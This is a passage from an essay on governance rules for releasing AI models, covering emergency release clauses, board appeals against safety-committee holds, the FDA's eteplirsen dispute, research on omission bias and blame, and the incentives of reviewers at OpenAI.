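| Duration | Seven days | Until someone independent has checked the suspicion |
| If the committee gives no answer | Permission ends | The stop continues and the full board takes over |
| Way back | Tested before release | Restart in stages, critical users first |

The trigger for an emergency release should be something an outsider can check afterwards. "Attackers are using this flaw" meets that test, while "exceptional circumstances" would leave an auditor in the same position as the State Department's inspector general. The officer who declares the emergency shouldn't be responsible for the product's revenue, so the head of security is a better choice than the head of product. Few emergencies are too urgent for a phone call, so if one committee member is always on call,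 the rules could require the officer to phone her first and act alone only if she doesn't answer within 30 minutes.

Emergency permission should expire automatically, and the officer shouldn't be able to renew it by declaring the same emergency again. Before the permission expires, the committee holds a *ratification* vote on whether the release may continue. If the vote is tied or never takes place, permission should end, even at a company that normally uses a veto rule. Otherwise the officer could use an emergency to get a release through without giving the committee its normal time to object.

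The requirement for a tested way back rules out publishing a model's weights under an emergency clause.

### A security patch on a Saturday night

Suppose a researcher reports at 10 p.m. on a Saturday that a simple trick disables the filter that stops a released model from helping with cyberattacks. Attackers are already using the trick. Engineers can fix the filter overnight, but the safety committee doesn't meet until Thursday.

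The company should first have on-call staff switch off the model's ability to run code, which the attacks depend on, and leave the rest of the service running. This takes minutes and needs no one's approval.

Whether the patch needs an override depends on how the company defines a release. OpenAI's framework would probably not require a new safety review for a repaired filter, because the repair adds no capability. Its security rules still call for testing and approval of changes, and for a way to undo them. The two-key clause is stricter, because the release system would reject the repaired model until both parties signed again.

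Under the emergency clause, the head of security phones the on-call committee member at 4 a.m. on Sunday and gets no answer. After 30 minutes, she declares the emergency and writes to the whole committee. Engineers rerun the quickest tests for dangerous capabilities, and she signs the patched version with a digital signature that expires in seven days. The signature covers only the repair. If the product team has added a new feature to the same update, the engineers must remove it, because it can wait until Thursday.

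On Thursday the committee reviews the test results and how many harmless requests the new filter blocks. If it ratifies the patch, the chief executive and the committee give their normal consent. If it refuses or can't decide, the patch has to come off by Sunday, but restoring the old version as it was would reopen the flaw. The rollback must therefore leave the model safe without the patch, in this case by restoring the old version with code execution still switched off.

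## Appeals to the full board

An *appeal* is a request for a higher body, usually the full board, to change the safety committee's decision. The losing side might appeal when the committee refuses to release a model or clears one that a member thinks is dangerous. Unlike the referral of a tied vote, an appeal can follow a clear decision, and it happens only if somebody brings it. An approval rule offers little protection if management can easily get the committee's refusals overturned.

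### The choices in an appeal clause

If only management may appeal, the board will hear appeals against holds but not against releases, so it can't correct wrong releases. To catch those, the clause must also let someone who objected to the release appeal, such as a committee member who voted no or a senior reviewer whose warning the committee rejected. Letting any employee appeal would catch more mistakes, but one determined objector could delay every launch. To limit this, a company could require an employee to find one committee member willing to support the appeal.

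The model should stay unreleased while the board considers an appeal. If appealing a hold suspended it, management could release a model just by filing an appeal. An appeal against a release should also pause the release, because the board can't undo it once outsiders have copied the weights. A limit of, say, ten days would prevent the objector from turning that pause into a permanent hold. If the board hasn't ruled by then, the committee's decision stands.

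The clause must also specify what the board examines. The board could make the decision again itself, which would let it correct a bad judgement, although directors outside the committee usually know less about the tests. It could check only the procedure, asking whether the committee saw all the evidence and heard the objectors. Or it could take a middle course and ask whether a reasonable committee could have made the same decision on the evidence. Under the last two options, the board will sometimes have to uphold decisions it disagrees with.

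Publishing reasons matters most when the board overturns a hold, because outsiders would otherwise see an ordinary launch and never learn that the committee had refused it.

### Six votes or eight

Suppose a board has eleven directors, five of whom form the safety committee. Under an approval rule, the committee refuses a release on 1 March. Management appeals, and the board meets on 12 March to decide the matter from scratch. All six directors outside the committee want the release, and the five committee members vote as they did before.

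| Committee's vote to refuse | Board votes for release | Simple majority (six votes) | Two-thirds (eight votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 6 | Release | Hold |
| 4–1 | 7 | Release | Hold |
| 3–2 | 8 | Release | Release |

If an appeal needs only a simple majority, the other six directors can overturn even a unanimous refusal, and the committee's approval right has only delayed the launch by eleven days. A two-thirds requirement restores most of the committee's power, because management then needs the votes of at least two committee members.

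The vote-counting rule can undo this protection. If committee members may not vote on appeals against their own decisions, only six directors vote, and a two-thirds rule requires four votes, the same as a simple majority. The clause should let committee members vote and require two-thirds of all directors in office, whether or not they attend. It should also bar the chief executive from voting on management's appeals. If she is one of the six directors outside the committee, this leaves only five possible votes for release, so a unanimous refusal by the committee would stand even under a simple majority rule.

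If overturning a release required a two-thirds vote, a model could go out even though seven of the eleven directors wanted to hold it. A company that worries more about wrong releases than wrong holds should let a simple majority stop a release.

### The approval of eteplirsen

In 2016, a senior reviewer at the FDA appealed his own agency's decision to approve eteplirsen, a Sarepta Therapeutics drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. This genetic disease affects about one boy in 3,600. Boys with the disease make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from the strain of movement. They gradually lose the ability to walk, and they die young. Eteplirsen is meant to make the muscle cells of about 13% of patients produce a shortened form of dystrophin. No other drug for the disease had FDA approval at the time.

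The dispute concerned *accelerated approval*, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a laboratory measure, such as the amount of a protein. That effect must be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, and the company must test for the benefit in later trials. In muscle samples from twelve boys, 48 weeks of eteplirsen had raised the protein dystrophin by 0.2% to 0.3% of its normal level. Ellis Unger, who ran the office that would normally have made the decision, thought patients would need about 10% of the normal level to benefit, according to BioPharma Dive.

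The FDA's outside advisers voted 7–6 against accelerated approval in April 2016, before the results from those twelve boys were available. The agency's review team unanimously opposed approval, as Unger told the officials who heard his appeal (*Agency Scientific Dispute*, 2016). Janet Woodcock, the director of the FDA's drug centre, overruled them on 14 July. She argued that nobody had established a minimum useful level of dystrophin and that the agency gave too little thought to the harm of refusing a drug that works. Unger appealed four days later.

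Unger's appeal went to a standing board on scientific disputes, which could examine only the procedure. Its chair was Luciana Borio, the FDA's acting chief scientist. In *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, Borio (2016) reported on 8 August that the drug centre had considered all the relevant evidence and given Unger an adequate chance to present his views. Unger had conceded that there was enough time for discussion. The board therefore advised against sending the case back to Woodcock.

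The report still strongly criticised how she had reached her decision. On 4 May, Woodcock had told the reviewers that she intended to approve the drug, before she had seen even their draft reviews. The board feared that this had "chilled scientific debate". When she later circulated her own draft decision, most of the team offered no criticism because they saw no point. The board also noted that only Woodcock had reviewed Unger's scientific objections, and that she had "resolved the conflict in her own favor". It urged the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or appoint a panel of experts. Borio added her own opinion that the data did not support approval.

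On 16 September, Califf deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA announced the approval on 19 September. He thought overruling a centre director would be appropriate only if her decision "could not be supported by the available data and information" (BioPharma Dive). He also said that he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved (Pink Sheet, *Exondys Approval*). In November, he gave as another reason for deferring that he didn't think a political appointee should be "delving into individual product decisions" (BioCentury, *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision*, 2016).

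### What the appeal could and could not correct

The dispute board could examine only the procedure, and Califf asked only whether the evidence could support Woodcock's decision, so nobody with the power to overturn the approval decided the scientific question from scratch.

Califf did look into Woodcock's conduct. Borio's report described her as saying that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", meaning that it couldn't afford to keep developing such drugs without an approval. This troubled Califf, so he asked her about it and concluded that she had decided on the scientific evidence alone. He also called for the correction or retraction of a 2013 article that had greatly overstated the drug's effect, according to Retraction Watch's *Amid controversial Sarepta approval decision, FDA head calls for key study retraction*. An appeal like this can uncover ignored evidence, an objector nobody heard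 or an improper motive. It can settle a disagreement between experts who have read the same data only if the person hearing it is willing to judge the science.

There is a good case for Califf's restraint. Woodcock had thirty years' experience at the FDA, and a commissioner who overruled scientists on one drug would face political pressure over the next one. But deferring to a subordinate's decision makes most sense when someone independent has already reviewed it, and Woodcock had both made this decision and judged the objections to it.

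The appeal also came too late to fix the original review, since the team had already stopped arguing. The dispute board thought another round of discussion with Woodcock would be futile. An AI company could avoid this problem by having its reviewers file written findings before any executive or committee member announces a view.

Sarepta itself later appealed when the FDA refused to approve golodirsen, a similar drug for patients with a different mutation. Peter Stein, a senior official in the FDA's drug centre, granted the appeal. Unger objected to relying on the same unproven measure again for a drug that also raised concerns about infections and kidney damage, according to Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*. Lawyers quoted in Citeline's *Did Sarepta Need To Tell Investors About Its Vyondys 53 Dispute Resolution* considered such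 appeals unlikely to succeed.

Later trials have not settled who was right about eteplirsen. Sarepta (2026) reported a trial of golodirsen and a third drug of the same type in 225 boys. After 96 weeks, treated boys climbed four steps slightly faster than those on a placebo, but the difference could have been due to chance (P = 0.309). Leaving out 23 boys whose first measurements fell during the Covid-19 disruption doubled the difference and gave it borderline statistical significance (P = 0.050). Such after-the-fact analyses are weaker evidence, because a company can try several and report the most favorable.

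These results support Unger's doubts about the measure, but they concern other drugs, and a trial can miss a small benefit. According to Sarepta, eteplirsen still had only accelerated approval in June 2026, almost ten years after the FDA approved it on condition that the company run further trials. Sarepta told investors that the three drugs together brought in about $240 million in the third quarter of 2026. If an AI company's board releases a model on appeal because the developer promises more tests, the permission should end on a fixed date unless the tests are finished and the results are good enough.

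### Who could hear an appeal at OpenAI

OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, let the board reverse management's release decisions, and the 2025 version kept this power. Neither version provided for appeals against the safety committee's decisions. Both predate the restructuring, so they don't specify which of the two current boards can reverse management. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has no appeal clause either.

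The company's board would be a poor choice to hear appeals. The memorandum places the committee under the nonprofit and bars the committee's chair from the company's board. If the company's board could overturn the committee's holds, the company would be judging appeals against the committee that supervises it.

The nonprofit's full board is the more natural choice, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If the committee still has five members, the numbers match the earlier example. The six directors outside the committee, all of whom would also be company directors, could overturn a unanimous hold by simple majority. Not For Private Gain points out that two of the nonprofit's directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. They might have to stand aside if their companies were waiting for the model.

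To reduce this overlap, the memorandum required that, within a year of the restructuring of 28 October 2025, at least one nonprofit director besides the committee's chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not yet named such a director. Paul Christiano's appointment that month appears to have met the requirement in time. However, the memorandum calls for a "current" nonprofit director, and Christiano doesn't qualify if that means someone who was already serving in October 2025.

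His appointment doesn't create an independent body for appeals. He and Zico Kolter are the only directors without a seat on the company's board, and both sit on the committee, so they would be hearing appeals against their own decisions.

The overlap could matter even though the company's directors must also ignore shareholders' interests when they decide on safety, because someone who discusses revenue at one meeting may find it hard to forget it at the next. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain doubts that even well-meaning directors can consistently keep the two roles apart. The memorandum requires annual training on these duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps to provide it. Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, so a director who kept a profitable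 model off the market could lose her seat on the company's board.

More directors who serve only the nonprofit would help, but the nonprofit has a financial interest too. It will receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias even the committee towards faster releases.

OpenAI's nonprofit could still create a right of appeal. It would probably have to notify the attorney general first, because letting the board overturn holds would materially change the committee's authority. It is less clear whether the board would have to give notice before overruling a single hold without a formal right of appeal.

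### Whether to allow appeals

An appeal process is useful because a committee can be wrong. Its members may misread a test, or a majority may oppose every release whatever the evidence. If nobody can overturn a mistaken decision to block a release, the board can only replace the members or reduce the committee's powers, which would weaken every later review. An appeal lets the board correct the decision about one model without changing the committee. It can also help if management has gained control of the committee, provided that a dissenting member or reviewer may appeal and the board is more independent than the committee.

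At most companies, an appeal moves the decision to people who know less about the model and have broader commercial duties. Management would probably bring most of the appeals, because a hold on a release costs it money immediately, while the people a wrong release might hurt don't yet know they would be affected.

The earlier example with four committee members gives an idea of the effect. Suppose management appeals every hold and the board decides afresh. It judges independently and as accurately as one committee member, so it releases 30% of the dangerous models that reach it and 80% of the safe ones. If the committee always acts, the results are:

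| | Approval rule, no appeal | Approval rule with this appeal | Veto rule, no appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models released | 8.4% | 35.9% | 34.8% |
| Safe models released | 81.9% | 96.4% | 97.3% |

An approval rule with easy appeals gives nearly the same results as a veto rule, even if the wording of the company's policy stays the same. The two-thirds requirement prevents most of this, but it leaves some wrong holds in place until the committee changes its mind.

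At OpenAI, no director is independent of both the committee and the company, so the two-thirds requirement should be combined with outside advice. Before voting to overturn a hold, the nonprofit's board could be required to get a written opinion from a panel of experts with no financial interest in the company. The FDA's dispute board recommended a similar step for eteplirsen. The nonprofit's board would keep the final decision but would have to publish the panel's conclusion with its own reasons, leaving out details that could help an attacker.

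## Blame and the incentives of reviewers

Members of a safety committee may think about the blame they would face for a mistake as well as about the evidence. One argument predicts that this makes reviewers too cautious under an approval rule and too permissive under a veto rule. It makes four claims:

1. When a released model causes harm, people can see the harm and trace it to whoever signed the approval.
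2. When a committee wrongly holds a model, the harm is spread over many people who never learn what they missed.
3. People judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act.
4. Reviewers try to avoid blame.

A reviewer who is worried about blame withholds her signature under an approval rule, which blocks the release, but stays silent under a veto rule, which allows it. She could do this even if her view of the model's danger were the same in both cases. The two rules would then lead to different outcomes even when every member votes on time, a possibility that the earlier formula for extra releases excludes.

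### When fear of blame distorts a decision

Fear of blame does no damage if the blame is in proportion to the harm. In the earlier example, where a wrong release did 50 times as much harm as a wrong hold, a model was worth releasing if the chance that it was dangerous was below about 2% (1 ÷ 51). A reviewer who expects 50 times as much blame for a wrong release as for a wrong hold will use the same limit.

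The figures below are invented. Reviewers at the regulator get far more blame for a wrong release if they signed for it than if they failed to object, and more blame for a mistaken objection than for a mistaken refusal to sign. At the company, the blame for either kind of wrong hold is 20 times higher than at the regulator, because a hold costs revenue and angers colleagues.

| | Blame for a wrong release | Blame for a wrong hold | She lets the model out if the chance of danger is below |
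|---|---|---|---|
| Blame in proportion to harm | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Regulator, approval rule | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Regulator, veto rule | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| Company, approval rule | 200 | 20 | 9% |
| Company, veto rule | 10 | 40 | 80% |

The regulator's reviewer behaves as the argument predicts. The company's reviewer is too permissive under both rules, but much more so under the veto rule. How people actually assign blame determines which rows are closest to the truth.

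### Acts and omissions

The best-known evidence for the third claim comes from *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991), by Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron. In one of their stories, a tennis player called John wants his opponent, Ivan, to fall ill before a match. John knows that Ivan is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing and plans to recommend the dressing to him. In one ending, John recommends it. In the other, Ivan orders it just before John can speak, and John says nothing. John's intention and the result are the same in both endings, but about a third of participants thought his behaviour was worse when he recommended the dressing. These participants tended to say that John hadn't caused the illness by keeping quiet. Psychologists use the term *omission bias* for the tendency to judge harmful acts as worse than equally harmful omissions.

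Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated the experiment with 313 people (*Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, 2020). Each participant read only one ending, so nobody could compare the two. Those who read about the recommendation still judged John more harshly, by a little under half a standard deviation. A 2022 meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman found a similar average effect across 21 samples, though the margin of error was wide and there were some signs that journals had favoured positive results.

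So the bias is probably real, but it is moderate, and most of the original participants didn't show it in the tennis story. It may also be weaker for reviewers than for a dinner companion. Jonathan Haidt and Baron found in 1996 that people distinguish less between acts and omissions when the person has a duty to prevent the harm. A director on a safety committee has that duty, so if she stays silent about a model she believes is dangerous, she can't easily excuse herself by saying she only failed to object.

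In one set of experiments in 2011, Peter DeScioli and colleagues had participants judge stories in which some wrongdoers pressed a button that had no effect except to show that they had chosen not to act. Participants condemned them as harshly as people who had caused the harm directly. This suggests that omissions attract less blame partly because they leave little evidence of a choice.

In the other set, one player could take money from another either by choosing to take it or by letting a clock run out. Players let the clock run out more often when a third person could punish them. This supports the fourth claim, and a reviewer faces a similar choice under a veto rule with a deadline. But the players risked only small sums, and none of them had a professional reputation to protect.

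### Whether drug regulators are too cautious

Drug regulation is the usual example for the first two claims. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained in 1974 that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise drug approvals, but the agency couldn't find one that had investigated a failure to approve a drug. A patient harmed by a drug knows its name, while someone who dies before a useful drug is approved usually doesn't know it exists.

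The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this hidden harm in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), a study of the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs worked. He used figures from before the law to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without it, and the actual number was less than half that. He then estimated that patients lost much more by having fewer effective new drugs than they saved by wasting less money on useless ones. On balance, he calculated, the law cost consumers as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug spending.

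Critics disputed both halves of the calculation. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) questioned whether sales figures measure how much good a drug does, since doctors and patients often can't tell. Other researchers doubted that the law had caused the whole decline. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had no similar law for most of the 1960s. Over the decade, the number of new drugs for each dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States, but it also fell about threefold in Britain, so something other than the American law was reducing the number of new drugs in both countries.

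Even if Peltzman's estimate is right, it is weak evidence about reviewers' motives, because proving that a drug works takes time and even a reviewer with no fear of blame would have had to wait for the same trials.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter offers a different account of the FDA's caution in *Reputation and Power* (2010). The agency's authority depends on its standing with doctors, scientists, Congress and patients, and companies and politicians defer to it because it is known for protecting patients. Approving a dangerous drug damages that reputation, and the damage is hard to repair because the agency can't undo the harm, whereas it can end a delay by approving the drug. On this account, the agency is cautious partly to protect its reputation, and individual reviewers may share that aim without fearing blame themselves.

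The same concern for reputation can make the FDA faster. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested at its headquarters to demand quicker access to experimental drugs. They were patients who knew what they were waiting for, so the harm from delay became visible. Carpenter found in a 2002 study that the agency approved drugs sooner when the disease had more press coverage and richer patient groups. The second claim therefore holds mainly for diseases that nobody campaigns about. The rush of approvals before FDA deadlines also shows that reviewers try to avoid whichever kind of failure people are counting.

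In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how strict the FDA's standard of evidence should be for each of 25 deadly diseases. By convention, a trial may have at most a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that does nothing. They calculated the best limit for each disease by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug with side effects against the harm of rejecting one that works. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and had no good treatment, the best limit was roughly 24% to 28%, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer it was between 1% and 2%, so the usual standard was too lenient.

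The standard was too strict for only some diseases, whereas it should have been too strict for all of them if blame simply made regulators too cautious. This result looks more like a fixed convention applied to different kinds of cases. It does support the argument about blame where patients are dying and have no alternative, which is where wrongly withholding a drug does the most harm. However, the calculation depends on how each kind of harm was valued, and the FDA sometimes accepts weaker evidence in practice, as it did for eteplirsen.

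### Who gets blamed inside an AI company

The people a hold hurts are easier to identify at an AI company than at a drug regulator. Managers know how much revenue a delay costs, employees with shares know how it could affect their value, and the team that built the model has to wait. Not everyone who might be hurt by a release knows about it. OpenAI's decision to hold GPT-6.1 Astra made headlines at once. The public has never learned who approved GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders couldn't blame a particular director if that model did harm.

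OpenAI's history gives reviewers reason to expect trouble if they obstruct management. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman for not being candid with it. Nearly all employees signed an open letter in response, and investors including Microsoft were in uproar, according to Newsio (2024). Altman returned within days. Fortune (2024) reports that three directors who focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats. Removing a chief executive is far more drastic than delaying a model, and Adam D'Angelo, who also voted for the removal, stayed on the board and now sits on the safety committee. Even so, directors could look back on this example when considering how colleagues would react to an unpopular decision.

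Pressure to meet launch dates can also affect the evidence before a committee sees it. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report, describes emails that two employees sent months before the Hugging Face attack because they worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. OpenAI said it takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them.

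A planned stock market listing could make delays even more visible, because anyone could see the cost of a postponed launch in the share price. Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and calls on the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing.

There is also substantial evidence on the other side. Zico Kolter testified in May 2026 that nobody had pushed back on the safety committee's delays. He is a university professor with no seat on the company's board, so he has less to fear from its managers than an employee does. The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra also suggests that managers sometimes reward caution or at least accept it.

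Outside pressure has also been increasing the penalty for wrong releases. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty Democratic members of the House wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. They were complaining about too little caution, as Congress had to the FDA in Schmidt's day. But such attention tends to follow incidents, so a reviewer deciding on a model before anything has gone wrong may feel little of it.

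### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. None of them was on the safety committee, but they did the kind of work it relies on. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committee and two other oversight groups, the three write that Wang helped to lead the company's work on safety cases. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

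OpenAI told the news agency AFP that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. After they published their letter, OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) includes both sides' accounts. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

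*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times, describes the events leading up to the dismissals. On 1 September a news site published details of Astra's design, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked to see the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in some of the researchers' chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with its investigation. Greenblatt denies leaking anything, and all three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. OpenAI said it hadn't approved use of the messaging app but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

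Wang's case is harder to follow. She said OpenAI told her it fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and she reported the latest incident herself. A spokeswoman then told the newspaper that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. Korbak wrote that he was told the reason for his firing only verbally, without details of what he had done or when, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

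Outsiders can't tell from this whether the three broke the rules. OpenAI says it found a breach of trust beyond what their letter describes, but it hasn't published its evidence. A company is entitled to protect its designs, and someone can both raise safety concerns and mishandle secrets.

The dismissals' effect on other reviewers depends more on what those reviewers think OpenAI punished than on who is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups, but this is a secondhand account from someone with a stake in the dispute. There is good evidence that OpenAI tolerated criticism before the dismissals. On 11 September Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. According to the researchers' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on slowing the pace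 of AI development. *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* in the Financial Express quotes the company as saying it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

Both accounts could be partly right. OpenAI may accept open disagreement among its staff and still punish unapproved contact with outsiders. A reviewer could then feel free to oppose a release but be afraid to ask an independent expert whether the tests were sound. That would weaken her vote, since she would have only the company's file to base it on.

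OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety, later said that he shared a planning document with outside researchers after removing sensitive details, and that a memo he sent to the board about weak security had counted against him. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. Two disputed cases don't prove a pattern, but they could easily make employees more careful about whom they talk to.

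### Signatures and written reasons

Signatures make members responsible for their decisions, but under an approval rule, usually only those who vote yes sign. That gives every member a reason to refuse. A company could instead have each member sign a form for every model, marked "release", "hold" or "undecided". This would help most under a veto rule, because members who would otherwise stay silent would have to record a choice. In the button experiment, participants condemned a recorded choice not to act as much as a harmful act.

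Requiring written reasons for both approvals and holds would make the two decisions equally laborious. If only a hold needs a ten-page explanation, a busy reviewer has a reason to approve the release. Members should write their reasons for an outside auditor or a future reader of the record, rather than for management, which everyone knows wants to launch. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999 and found that people think more carefully when they have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. When they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it.

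The auditor should also judge the committee's reasoning by what its members knew at the time. In experiments by Baron and John Hershey (1988), people rated the same medical decision as worse when the patient died. A committee that expects to be judged by the outcome after an incident will write down its reasoning in a way that protects itself.

### Terms and pay

A reviewer who wants another term has a reason to please whoever can reappoint her. A single fixed term removes that reason. The head of the US Government Accountability Office, for example, serves one term of 15 years, and the president can't dismiss him. Fifteen years is too long for AI, where a reviewer's technical knowledge could be out of date in three years, but a five-year term might work. A fixed term protects a reviewer only if the company can't remove her early for anything but misconduct. It also protects a bad reviewer,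 which is one reason to allow appeals.

Reviewers' pay should not depend on launches. Committee members could receive a flat fee and no shares, and the same should apply to any analysts who work for them. Removing the financial incentive is hard at OpenAI, because even a director without shares serves a nonprofit whose grants depend on its stake in the company, worth close to $200 billion according to Not For Private Gain. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is a co-founder with a very large shareholding. Flat pay also doesn't reduce the wish to be liked by colleagues, which may be a stronger influence than money on someone who sees the product team every day.

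### Protection for people who disagree

Since at least 2024, when current and former staff of AI companies wrote a letter calling for a way to warn of danger without retaliation, employees have asked for protection. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, covers that letter and a dispute over agreements that barred departing OpenAI staff from criticising the company. California's 2025 law on frontier AI now protects employees responsible for assessing the gravest risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't give the same protection to employees who take their concerns to an outside safety group, the kind of contact at issue in October.

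Clear rules on what employees may share would prevent some of these disputes. Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff access much like an employee's and told its own staff to share information with them, except for listed categories such as model designs. Anthropic researchers can therefore check the list before a conversation. OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors provide some of this clarity. According to thezvi, Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

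A safety committee could require the company to give it notice and written reasons before dismissing anyone who prepared evidence for the committee. The employee could then reply. This would delay some justified dismissals by a few days. It wouldn't stop managers from passing over a critic for promotion or leaving her out of meetings, which are much harder for a committee to detect than a dismissal.

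### Scoring past decisions

Scoring members' forecasts afterward could reward accuracy instead of caution or permissiveness. Before each vote, members would write down the probability of an event that anyone can check, such as an outsider breaking the model's safeguards within 90 days. The *Brier score* is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the safeguards break and 0.01 if they hold.

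Suppose that safeguards break on 2 of 20 models. A member who always forecast a 60% chance of a break would average a score of 0.34, and one who always forecast 10% would average 0.09, so blanket pessimism would show up in the scores. But a member who always forecast 0% would average 0.10, almost as good as the member who forecast 10%. When the event is rare, it takes many forecasts to tell a good reviewer from a complacent one. No company will see enough catastrophes to score members on them, so it would have to use more common events, and forecasting those may take different skills.

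Decisions to hold a model are also hard to score, because nobody sees what the model would have done if released. If scores cover only released models, wrong holds never count against anyone. The company could have outside testers keep examining a sample of held models, or track what happens when a competitor releases a model with similar abilities. If customers use that model for six months without serious harm, the hold looks more doubtful, though differences in safeguards could explain the result.
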